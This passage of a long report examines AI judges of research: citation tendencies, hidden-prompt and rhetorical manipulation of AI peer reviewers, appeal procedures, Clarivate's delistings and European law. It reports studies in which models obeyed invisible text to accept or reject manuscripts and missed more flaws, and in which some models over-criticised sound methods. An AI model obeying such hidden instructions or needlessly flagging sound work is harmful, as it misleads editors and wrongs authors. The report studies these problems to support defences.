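Evidence from actual use partly contradicts this. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed visits to the preprint server arXiv before and after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, and more books. Researchers who started writing with language models also cited slightly newer and less-cited work. The study can't establish that AI caused these changes, and its data end in June 2024, before tools that search and write whole reports became common. Overall, the evidence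 consistently suggests that AI tools favour recent work, but it is mixed on whether they favour famous work.

### What the tools disclose

OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, discloses some of its reasons for citing a source. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels that mark a source as highly relevant, published in a top journal, or new. These labels help a doctor understand why a study appears in an answer, but they do not explain why another study is missing or how much weight a journal's prestige gets relative to relevance.

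In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated. Most were recent and from high-impact journals. The researchers did not test whether the sources supported the answers.

Commercial agreements may also affect what the tool cites. In February 2025 OpenEvidence (2025) announced a contract that gives it everything the New England Journal of Medicine and its sister journals have published since 1990. A doctor reading an answer can't tell whether a study from another journal was left out because it was weaker or because the tool could not read the full text.

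Researchers who use such tools may know little more. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a meta-analysis that used Elicit, reports that the platform, not the reviewers, chose the language model for each task. Another team that repeats the search may get different studies without knowing why.

### A public notice or a silent change

A retraction notice and an unannounced change in a finding's weight can have the same effect on a conclusion, but readers can respond to them in very different ways.

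| | Retraction notice | Unannounced reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Anyone who looks up the paper | Often only the operator of the tool |
| Reason | Usually stated | Usually not stated |
| Effect on the study | Readers should stop relying on it | It counts for a little less or disappears |
| When it takes effect | When a reader or reviewer notices it | At once, in every result the tool produces |

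The last row is the best argument for reweighting. Retraction notices are public, but many people miss them. In the VITALITY study, 38% of the affected reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Language models often miss retractions too. A search service that automatically excluded retracted trials would protect readers who hadn't seen the notice, and anyone who questioned the exclusion could look up the reason.

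A service that demotes papers because of a journal's published decision can point to that decision, but an operator who relies on a model's own score has none to cite. Mistakes are also harder to discover. Researchers whose paper is wrongly retracted will probably complain, but if it is wrongly demoted they may not know, and the operator may take their silence as a sign that the ranking works. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the demotions were correct without a list of the demoted papers.

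Publishing the weights would remove much of this difference. A meta-analyst can report the pooled effect of the two trials as 0.20 without quality scores and 0.10 with them, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rater. A search tool can list the studies it found but did not cite, and record the date when it changes its ranking method. Al Kalbani and colleagues want future tests of AI literature searches to require a complete list of articles from every tool. In their own test, Google's Gemini reported 35 relevant articles but named only 16, so the researchers could not check the other 19.

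## Can authors or outsiders manipulate an AI judge?

Authors can change the verdicts of many AI judges without changing their research. Some models reverse their recommendation when a manuscript contains instructions hidden from human readers. Ordinary-looking text written to please the judge has a smaller and less reliable effect. The person asking for the verdict can also try to influence it, but in a 2026 test, confident users almost never got a model to approve flawed methods.

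Most of the evidence comes from simulated peer review. It matters for published work too, because an AI judge may later read the same text, including any hidden parts the publisher did not remove.

### Hidden instructions

In July 2025, instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reports were found in 18 manuscripts on arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules.

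In May 2025, Choi, Jun and colleagues gave Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini four versions of a urology paper, three of them with planted flaws (*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, 2026). Each model reviewed each version 30 times with invisible text instructing it to recommend acceptance and 30 times without. The models recommended acceptance nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and never without it, even for the version with no planted flaws.

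The instruction also made the models worse at finding flaws. They identified every planted flaw in 18.9% of reviews without it and 8.5% with it. Nearly all of this drop came from the version with flawed methods, where the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. In the other two flawed versions, the models almost never found every flaw, with or without the instruction.

When the researchers told the models to be strict, Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time, and GPT-4o mini asked for only minor revisions. *Invisible Text Injection*, the study's 2025 preprint, adds a condition in which the researchers told the models to reject the paper. The hidden text then no longer raised scores significantly, but it still made the models worse at detecting flaws. An editor who saw the harsh verdict would have had no reason to suspect that hidden text had affected the review.

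That experiment used one paper and small models that developers have since replaced. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 on 180 real manuscripts, half of them already published. The researchers hid an instruction in each manuscript to do the opposite of what the model had first recommended. The recommendation changed in 84.4% of cases, and in 76.8% when the researchers warned the models about hidden text. After the warning, DeepSeek detected the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4%.

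The models had initially accepted most of the manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 hidden instructions were to reject the paper. The study is therefore mainly evidence that hidden text can get a paper rejected. An outsider could harm someone else's work this way if the judge read an altered copy, which is a good reason to give it only the publisher's file. However, Claude may have rejected some papers because someone had tampered with them, not because it obeyed the hidden text. After the warning, it noticed nearly all the hidden text and turned 67 of 148 acceptances into rejections, but only 3 of 32 rejections into acceptances.

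Some newer models resist hidden instructions much better. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 machine-learning papers from three conferences. The table gives results for papers that each model had scored below 8 out of 10 before the researchers added a hidden instruction. The ranges cover the three conferences.

| Model | Version from | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
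|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |

The newest of these models is also one of the most easily manipulated, so a newer model is not necessarily more resistant. GPT-5.4 is a severe reviewer that rarely gives an 8, but severity alone does not explain its resistance, because its scores seldom rose at all. A different instruction might still work better against it, since the comparison between models tested only one instruction.

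Developers are also building defences specifically for AI reviewing, such as *SafeReview* (2026). A simpler precaution is to compare the text a machine extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, and have a person check any differences.

Conferences and governments have responded with rules. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI conferences, CVPR and ICLR, now treat hidden instructions as collusion. A third, ICML, can extend the penalty to an author's other submissions and to those of co-authors. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) notes that guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI.

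Conferences also hide text in papers themselves, to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 after such a check. NeurIPS did something similar, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports complaints that the practice erodes trust. These traps work only on models that follow hidden text, so a reviewer whose model resists manipulation by authors may go undetected.

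Human reviewers cannot follow an instruction hidden in a paper because they do not see it. The nearest equivalent in human review is a collusion ring, whose members agree to favour one another's papers. A hidden instruction requires only a susceptible model, without the willing members a ring needs, any of whom might expose it.

### Writing for the judge

Hidden text is clear evidence of an attempt to cheat, but a reworded abstract is not, because honest authors reword abstracts all the time. Science News headlined Ananya's July 2026 report *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, a strong claim that fits the results on hidden instructions better than those on rewording.

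Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 conference papers without new experiments or human supervision. The rewriting cost about 25 cents per paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most changes were stylistic. The more substantive edits mostly added interpretations that the results did not support, so an honest author who accepted them without checking could publish false claims.

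Li, Zhang and colleagues changed only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers and kept the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. When they counted the best of three rewriting strategies for each paper, scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Some of the successes were probably luck, because each strategy had a 5% chance of passing the statistical test by accident. With three strategies, up to 15% of papers could have passed even if the wording made no difference.

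They also tried the strongest strategy on 20 papers from the journal Nature Communications, which are closer to what a judge of published research would read. It succeeded on four papers (20%) with Gemini and on one (5%) with GPT-5.4 Mini, about what chance alone would produce.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of wording change AI reviewers' scores. Two models rewrote 120 papers in opposite directions, for example making claims of novelty bolder or more cautious, and five AI reviewers scored the results. Bolder claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19 points on average, while more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. Tying conclusions more closely to the settings tested in each paper lowered scores by 0.29 points.

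Applying every supposedly helpful change at once did not reliably raise scores. Rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 raised them by 0.38 points on average, but those by GPT-5.5 raised them by only 0.03, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's versions lower than the originals. Stricter instructions not to reward presentation for its own sake lowered scores by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

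The penalty for caution is the most worrying of these results for evidence grading. A researcher who says that a finding may not hold outside one hospital could get a lower score than one who plays this down. Confident writing may impress human readers too, but their tastes differ, and an author can rarely find out in advance what a particular referee likes.

If an AI judge is published, authors can run it on as many drafts as they like and choose the one that scores highest. Suppose the judge always gives the same text the same score, but the scores for equally accurate wordings of a paper follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An author who tries 20 wordings and keeps the best can expect to gain about 0.9 points without improving the research. If the differences came from randomness in the judge instead of the wording, the gain would vanish when the judge scored the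 paper again. Consistency, though otherwise a virtue in a judge, therefore makes this kind of manipulation more rewarding.

Authors could not have tuned older papers for an AI judge that did not yet exist. A detector that does well on those papers may do worse on papers written after its release. For example, a paper mill with access to the cancer classifier could reword titles and abstracts until the classifier no longer flagged them.

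Error checkers can help honest and dishonest authors alike. When GRIM shows that a mean is impossible, an honest author checks the data for the mistake, while a fabricator changes the mean to the nearest possible value. A language model can likewise help a careful researcher remove contradictions from a draft or help a fabricator make invented results agree with one another.

As more authors check their drafts this way, the absence of flags becomes weaker evidence that the data are real. Suppose a checker catches 80 of 100 fabricated papers. If half of the fabricators run it first and fix whatever it reports, it will catch only about 40. Fraudsters can also learn what to fix from human referees, by revising a rejected paper and trying another journal, but each round of review can take months. Evidence from outside the paper, such as a trial registration that predates the results, is harder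 to alter.

### Pressure from the person asking

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy, so a confident user might get a flawed study approved. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) tested this with 20 short excerpts describing clinical research methods, ten with one major flaw each and ten corrected versions of the same excerpts. They varied the user's claimed expertise and the framing of the request, which in some versions expressed confidence or appealed to authority. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a flawed excerpt in only 3 of 2,100 responses.

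The models erred mainly by criticising sound methods. OpenAI's models recommended major revision in 48.8% of their responses to the corrected excerpts, and Anthropic's did so in 14.5%. Confident framing and appeals to authority seemed to make these false alarms more likely, although the overall effect of framing was not statistically significant.

This is reassuring about a single confident request, but the test does not show what happens when a user keeps arguing, because each request was independent. A model that objects to nearly half of all sound methods will also seldom approve a bad one, whatever the user says. That explains less of the result for Anthropic's models, which objected to far fewer sound methods.

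Someone who wants a particular verdict may do better by choosing which model to use. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles published in 2026 in journals that included Nature, Science and Cell. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and the harshest for all of them. A critic could therefore get an unfavourable report on any of these papers from the harshest model, and the authors could usually respond with a more favourable one from the most lenient. A harsh report also doesn't prove that the model checked the paper carefully. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each paper, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

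The wording of the instructions can matter as much. In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, 93.1% of DeepSeek's ratings under one version of the instructions were an 8, so it could barely separate good papers from bad.

Editors can also pick referees whom they expect to be harsh or kind, and a junior reviewer may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. But someone using an AI judge can run it 50 times in an afternoon and show only the most convenient verdict, which an editor cannot do with human referees. Anyone who publishes an AI verdict could prevent this by fixing the model and the request in advance and disclosing every run.

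### Famous names

An author's reputation can affect a verdict even when nobody is trying to manipulate the judge. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) cite earlier work on biases, learned by models from human text, that favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame. They also list bias over author characteristics as a known problem of human review. In their own experiments, they found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Prestige bias in AI judges is therefore a weak reason to prefer human judges, though it should still be corrected.

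Reputation can also harm people, as when chatbots reported retractions for researchers who merely shared Joachim Boldt's surname. A judge that favours famous names gives authors a reason to add a well-known colleague who did little of the work.

This bias is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because researchers can give a model the same paper twice under different author names. Removing the names partly reduces the bias, but it works less well for published papers than for new manuscripts, since a model may recognise a well-known paper from its training or find it online.

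### Keeping the method secret

Operators could make tuning harder by keeping the model and its instructions secret, so that authors cannot practise on them, but the evidence suggests this would help only somewhat. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tried their abstracts on models and instructions they had not tuned them for, fewer succeeded, but those that did gained about as much as before. An author could therefore practise on a public model and still hope to benefit. Secrecy would do even less against instructions hidden in the text, since a simple request for a good review worked on several models without the attacker knowing how they had been told to judge.

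Secrecy would also have serious drawbacks. Outsiders could not easily test the judge for prestige bias or for a tendency to penalize caution. Schmidt could show which results statcheck mishandles because its method was public. An author who does not know the grounds for a verdict has little chance of answering it. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the instructions, model versions and other details of any AI tool they use in reviewing.

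Operators can make tuning less worthwhile without hiding the method. They could score several neutral rewordings of each paper and average the results, so that no single phrasing matters much. They could also announce that they will ask a random tenth of authors for their raw data, and keep only the selection secret. Some fabricators would invent the raw data too, but that takes more work than rewording an abstract and gives investigators more to check.

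## Can the people judged contest the verdict?

Authors and publishers can usually object to an adverse verdict, but they seldom get everything they would need to overturn a wrong one. Contestability is the practical ability of those affected by a verdict to learn its grounds, answer it and have it changed. It has six requirements:

- notice before the verdict takes effect;
- reasons specific enough to answer, such as the number, image or passage at fault;
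- access to the evidence, including the tool's output and version;
- enough time to reply;
- a decider who did not make the first finding;
- a remedy that reaches the people who saw the accusation.

A procedure can meet several of these requirements and still fail the author. The statcheck reports on PubPeer gave exact reasons, but authors were notified only when the reports went public. The remedy is the easiest to forget. If 5,000 people see a false flag and only 200 of them see the correction, the other 4,800 may still distrust the paper even though the author won the dispute.

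### How editors retract a paper

COPE advises editors but cannot retract papers itself. Its current retraction guidelines date from September 2025. COPE says retraction is meant to correct the literature, not punish authors, and accepts that unreliable findings can come from honest mistakes. The case for retraction therefore stands if the findings are still unreliable, even when an author proves good faith.

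The guidelines give editors three main responses to a problem, which Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises as follows.

| Notice | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct |
| Expression of concern | Significant and credible concerns, but inconclusive evidence, an unfinished investigation or data that the authors cannot supply at once |
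| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings, fabrication or misconduct; authorship that nobody can verify; a review whose conclusions rely on corrected or retracted work |

The 2025 version of the guidelines also counts undisclosed use of AI as misrepresentation, which is a ground for retraction. The guidelines call for clear evidence, and an editor who runs a suspect paper through an AI detector gets only a score.

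JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* states the usual rule that editors may retract a paper or issue an expression of concern even if every author disagrees. Under the new COPE guidelines, as Retraction Watch reports, editors should not wait for uncooperative authors or for the outcome of a university's investigation. But when a journal retracts hundreds of papers at once because of organised fraud, the new guidelines recommend offering a fresh review to authors who may have had no part in it before the notices appear.

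COPE's advice on AI tools is older and weaker. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021) is a discussion document, not formal policy, although *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, still pointed editors to it. The COPE document recommends that journals not base retractions, expressions of concern or reports to an author's institution solely on an AI system's decision. It also says that authors have a right to know where a journal used AI, and that they can challenge a decision based on it through the same procedure as any other. The publisher remains accountable under this advice.

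An editor who approves a machine's recommendation without reading the paper could claim that the decision was not made "solely" by the machine. The ordinary procedure may also send the complaint back to the person who made the decision. Under COPE's guidelines, the decision is taken away from an editor who is compromised or has a conflict of interest, but having made the first finding does not obviously count as either.

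### Clarivate's delistings in 2023

The largest known case of an AI system helping to decide which journals count began at the start of 2023. Clarivate had built a tool to find "outlier characteristics", signs that a journal might no longer meet the criteria for the Web of Science, and it flagged more than 500 journals. Clarivate's *Supporting integrity of the scholarly record* reports that by March editors had delisted more than 50 of them for failing the criteria, and that investigations were continuing. Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* (2023) reports that an analysis of the revised list found 82 titles missing.

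The delisted journals included the International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH), which had published 17,455 papers in 2022. Its publisher, MDPI, gave its account in *Clarivate Discontinues IJERPH and JRFM Coverage in Web of Science (Update)* (2023). Clarivate told MDPI on 15 March that it had stopped covering the journal as of 13 February. The journal had failed the Content Relevance criterion, meaning that it published papers outside its stated scope. MDPI said it had received no warning, had learned of the evaluation only once it was complete, and had not received the data or detailed findings behind the decision.

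IJERPH was publishing about 60 papers a day, so the backdating would have affected roughly 1,800 papers published in the 30 days between the date of removal and the notice. MDPI complained that Clarivate refused to index them. Their authors had chosen an indexed journal and could not have known that it had been removed.

Clarivate says that people made the decisions. Anna Treadway, an executive editor at the Web of Science, told a conference that the tool is only used to set priorities and that a flag never removes a journal automatically. *Supporting integrity of the scholarly record* (Treadway, 2024) includes an example of a false positive. Consistent with this account, about nine in ten of the flagged journals were still listed in March, though some investigations were unfinished. Treadway also described a second tool that uses machine learning to find articles that appear out of scope,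 which editors then check. It is not publicly known whether this tool played any part in the IJERPH decision.

Human review made errors less likely, but it did not make the verdict easier to contest. MDPI could not comment on the evidence before the decision, and the same would have been true without AI. Clarivate had rejected journals' appeals before the tool existed. In 2020, editors of the journal *Body Image* and supporters of a forensic genetics journal did not dispute the self-citation counts, but argued that high rates were natural in a small field. Clarivate rejected both appeals, as Retraction Watch's *Major indexing service rejects appeals by two suppressed journals* (2020) recounts.

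MDPI appealed on 31 March 2023 and also lost. The verdict may well have been right. Journalology's *Rise and fall*, an issue of a newsletter for journal editors, looked at papers from that January and agreed that some had very little to do with environmental research or public health. It also stressed that Clarivate had not delisted the journal for paper mills or large-scale misconduct. That distinction was easy to miss because Clarivate announced the delisting alongside the removal of journals known for paper-mill articles.

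### What it cost the authors

Papers outside a journal's scope can be sound, and most IJERPH authors had presumably written about public health anyway. The delisting hurt them because universities and funders treat the Web of Science as a list of approved journals. A delisted journal loses its impact factor, and work published there may no longer count towards a promotion or a grant.

MDPI paused the journal and let authors withdraw their papers. Output fell from about 60 papers a day to about 11, and Journalology infers from this that around five in six authors left. Those who left were better off than authors whose papers had already appeared, because they could still submit their work elsewhere.

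Parodi (2024), in *Análisis de las consecuencias y del impacto de la desindexación*, measured the effect of IJERPH's delisting on the field of public, environmental and occupational health, where the journal had published 22.5% of the indexed papers in 2022. The field's indexed output fell by more than 30% in 2023. Among researchers who had often published in IJERPH, it fell by half, and other large journals did not take up the missing papers. The delisting cannot account for the whole fall, because the field lost more papers than IJERPH had published. Clarivate removed other journals in the same month, and research on Covid-19 was probably declining.

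None of these researchers could appeal. Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process* allows only publishers to appeal and leaves it to them to tell authors the outcome. A publisher with 200 other indexed journals may decide how hard to press an appeal for different reasons than a doctoral student with one paper would.

### Holds, retractions and second chances

Clarivate's procedure now gives publishers earlier notice. When an initial review finds a concern valid, Clarivate puts the journal on hold, marks it publicly and contacts the publisher. Clarivate reports that most holds last about six weeks. If the journal passes, Clarivate adds the papers missed during the hold to the index. Since 2024, publishers who investigate problems and correct the record may keep their listing or be excluded for less than the usual two years.

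The policy should make publishers less afraid to look for problems. Chemistry World's *How Clarivate is clamping down on bad actors in academic publishing* mentions Bioengineered, a journal whose own staff discovered its paper-mill problem. The journal had retracted more than 80 papers, with hundreds more under suspicion, when Clarivate delisted it.

Heliyon, a very large journal from Cell Press, had a better outcome. Clarivate put it on hold in September 2024 and restored it on 14 May 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026). During the hold, the journal issued 1,197 notices, including 687 retractions and 80 expressions of concern. Clarivate then added the journal's missing papers to its index.

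A hold can do as much damage as a delisting, although Clarivate describes it as neutral. Heliyon published more than 17,000 papers in 2024 and about 3,000 in 2025, a fall of over 80%, similar to that at IJERPH. Stricter editing during the audit may explain some of the decline. The notices concerned only about 3% of the papers Heliyon had published in 12 years, but everyone who published there during the hold waited up to 20 months for their papers to be indexed.

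The appeal itself remains weak. The editorial team that makes the decisions also reviews the appeals, gives them lower priority than new evaluations and issues a final ruling. Clarivate tells the publisher which criteria the journal failed, but does not share the details of concerns that users have sent in. It also disregards corrective action taken after the decision, which is reasonable because the purpose of an appeal is to check whether the decision was right when Clarivate made it. The secrecy is harder to justify, because a publisher can answer a complaint without learning who made it.

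Public evidence avoids part of this problem. In 2026 Clarivate put several surgery journals on hold a week after Retraction Watch reported that one of them required authors to cite certain reporting guidelines. The publisher could read the accusation and reply to it point by point.

### Answering a p-value, a score and a critique

An appeal procedure helps only if the verdict contains something to appeal against. Three common outputs of automated judging differ greatly in how much they contain.

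| | Recalculated p-value | Classifier's score | Language model's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | The three numbers that disagree | Often none beyond the score | Objections in plain language |
| What the author can check | The whole calculation | Little without the model and its training data | Each objection, but not how the model weighed them |
| A good answer | A misread number or a legitimate adjustment | Outside evidence, such as raw data | A rebuttal of each objection |
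| What a successful appeal can fix | The rule, and every paper it misjudged | Usually one paper's label | Usually one paper's review |

An author accused of reporting a wrong p-value can settle the matter in minutes, perhaps by pointing out that the program misread the type of test. The critic and the author can run the same calculation, so an independent person needs only basic statistics to decide who is right.

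By comparison, an author whose paper scores 0.93 on the paper-mill classifier might ask for reasons and learn which sentences scored highest. These may be routine sentences about cell growth that also appear in hundreds of genuine papers. The text does resemble paper-mill text, so the author cannot contest the score on that ground. The useful reply is to produce laboratory notebooks, original images or cell samples, so the author has to prove that the work took place because of a score whose false-positive rate is disputed. If the paper is old, the author may have lost those records through no fault of their own.

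Anyone who acts on a classifier's score should first find a concrete problem, such as a duplicated image or a gene sequence that does not match its label. The accusation then rests on that problem alone, so the author can answer it without knowing anything about the classifier.

A critique written by a language model looks much easier to contest because it comes with arguments. If it claims that a proof fails at the third step, the author can defend that step. But a model can write ten objections in a minute, and an author may need an hour to refute each one. If the editor reruns the model after each reply and gets ten more, the author can never finish. A fair procedure would have a person select the objections that matter before the author sees them, and let the author's reply to those settle the case. If a later run finds a serious new fault, the editor can open a new case with its own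 notice and time to reply.

### When the explanation is not the cause

An author can refute every objection and still not change the verdict, because the reasons a language model writes down may not be what produced its score. If the model gives the score first, it writes the explanation to fit that score. If it writes the explanation first, the score can still depend on features of the paper that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the writing style or the authors' names.

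In the experiments on hidden text in the previous section, for example, three models recommended accepting a paper almost every time it contained an invisible instruction and never when it did not. Any merits those reviews praised were present in both versions, so they cannot explain the difference. In the tests on rhetoric, bolder claims of novelty also raised scores, although the research had not changed.

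Finding the cause of a low score requires changing the paper and running the judge again. Suppose a model gives a trial 4 out of 10, with the explanation that 40 participants are too few. A tester changes 40 to 400 throughout the paper, adjusts the statistics to match and runs the model several times, since its scores vary. If the average stays at 4, the small sample was not keeping the score down. If removing the name of the authors' country raises the average to 7, the explanation left out the real reason for the low score. An author who replied only to the point about sample size would not have addressed that reason.

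Authors cannot test a verdict without access to the AI judge, but unlimited access would let them tune their papers to it. An independent reviewer could run the tests for them. The reviewer would need a record of the model version and instructions behind the original verdict, because nobody can repeat or test a verdict without one.

The written objections can still be useful, because an invalid proof is invalid regardless of why the model flagged it. A person who checks an objection can rely on that check and ignore the score, but an institution that acts on the score needs to know what determines it.

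### Flags published before anyone checks them

YesNoError, the cryptocurrency project, displayed many of its flags publicly before any person had verified them. This reverses the order of a fair procedure, because the accusation spreads first and the author must then persuade the operator to take it down. By then, search engines and other AI systems may have copied it.

Authors might sue for defamation, which means a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The law varies by country, but much depends on the flag's content. A flag such as "This mean is impossible for 20 whole-number ratings" includes the reason for the verdict and is easy to defend if true. "This paper is probably fabricated", supported only by a secret score, suggests misconduct and gives readers no way to judge for themselves.

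American law strongly protects opinions that rest on disclosed facts. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a Harvard professor's defamation claims against Data Colada, a blog whose writers had explained in detail why they believed some of the professor's data were false. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm and protects defendants who prove that a statement is true. It also gives special protection to peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals, but this would not cover a flag posted on a website without such review.

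Liability is less clear when a chatbot invents the accusation. In 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. This was partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and did not believe it. Someone who published an invented retraction notice like the one in Thelwall's test as fact would have a weaker defence.

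Lawsuits are a poor way to correct the scientific record. They are expensive and slow, and damages do not restore a paper's standing. The threat of a lawsuit can also silence a critic who is right. An operator could avoid most of these disputes by having a person confirm each flag and giving the author a few weeks to reply before the flag is posted.

### Do European rules on automated decisions apply?

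Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Where the law permits such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

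Clarivate's delistings probably fall outside this rule, because editors made the decisions and the GDPR protects individuals, not journals. A flag on a named author's paper is a closer case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and comments on a researcher's paper look similar. But a flag that nobody acts on may not count as a decision with significant effects, and the GDPR also requires member states to make allowances for academic and journalistic expression.

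A university that relied on automated scores would be more open to legal challenge. In 2023 the same court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it to grant or refuse loans. A researcher could argue by analogy that an AI judge's score decides a promotion if the committee always follows it. A committee member signing without considering the case would not count as real human involvement.

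The court added in 2025 that people subject to such decisions can ask for an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A language model's fluent explanation may not meet this requirement, since it may not describe how the model produced the score.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes evaluating workers' performance and deciding on promotions, but not judging published research. For listed uses, the Act provides a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone. The same AI judge could therefore be covered when a university uses it to assess staff but not when a journal uses it to screen papers. Researchers outside the EU usually have to rely on their employer's procedures.

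### Would appeals protect bad papers?

Critics of strong appeal rights can point out that journals are already far too slow to act. A quarter of the retracted trials in the VITALITY study had stood for more than seven years before retraction. In the meantime, doctors may treat patients based on a fabricated trial. People who invent data also have an incentive to use any available procedure to delay the outcome.

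This is a serious objection, but most of the known delay does not come from appeals. Journals often leave known faults uncorrected, as with the genetics papers that Byrne's team identified. Retraction Watch notes that journals sometimes take years to begin an investigation. Once a journal decides to retract a paper, the notice can take many months to appear, according to Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who investigates unreliable papers. Grey would like journals to publish notices within a few weeks of deciding to retract. COPE declined to set a deadline because cases differ so much.

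Deadlines would help readers more than removing the right to reply. If authors had 30 days to answer and a second editor had 30 days to decide, an appeal would add two months to a process that now often takes years. A missed deadline would count as no reply, consistent with COPE's advice not to wait for uncooperative authors.

Editors can also warn readers before reaching a verdict. COPE recommends an expression of concern when a credible problem will take several months to resolve. The warning protects readers while the authors look for their data, and the editor can withdraw it if the concern proves unfounded. But a warning also does harm, as Heliyon's hold did, and COPE allows some expressions of concern to become permanent. A person should therefore confirm a specific problem before the journal issues a warning, especially when the concern began with an automatic flag.

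How long a warning can be delayed should depend on what readers might do with the paper. If an editor confirms that a trial of a drug now in use contains impossible data, the editor should publish a warning the same day and hear the authors afterwards. For a 15-year-old paper that nobody has cited recently, readers lose little if the authors have a month to reply first.

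## Does automated judging concentrate power over what counts as known?

Automated judging can concentrate power over what counts as known in three ways. Many institutions may rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes. One owner may control the tool and change it at will. A government or company may choose which findings to audit. Researchers have measured shared mistakes among language models, though mostly on tasks other than judging papers. The evidence on the other two ways comes from a machine-written encyclopedia, a few government uses of AI and a tool funded by the chemical industry. None of these cases shows a government using an AI judge to discredit published findings.

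### What ten verdicts are worth

Suppose ten journals each ask an AI judge about the same paper, and all ten judges call it unreliable. If the judges make mistakes independently, the paper probably is unreliable, and its author has little hope of persuading anyone otherwise. But if they tend to go wrong on the same papers, the ten verdicts may be hardly better evidence than one.

A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. Let n be the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones:

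effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their error by n. When the judges' errors correlate at r, averaging divides it only by n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges.

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
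|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit in the last column matters most in practice. At a correlation of 0.4, an institution that pays for 90 more judges gains about a third of a vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives this limit for panels of AI judges.

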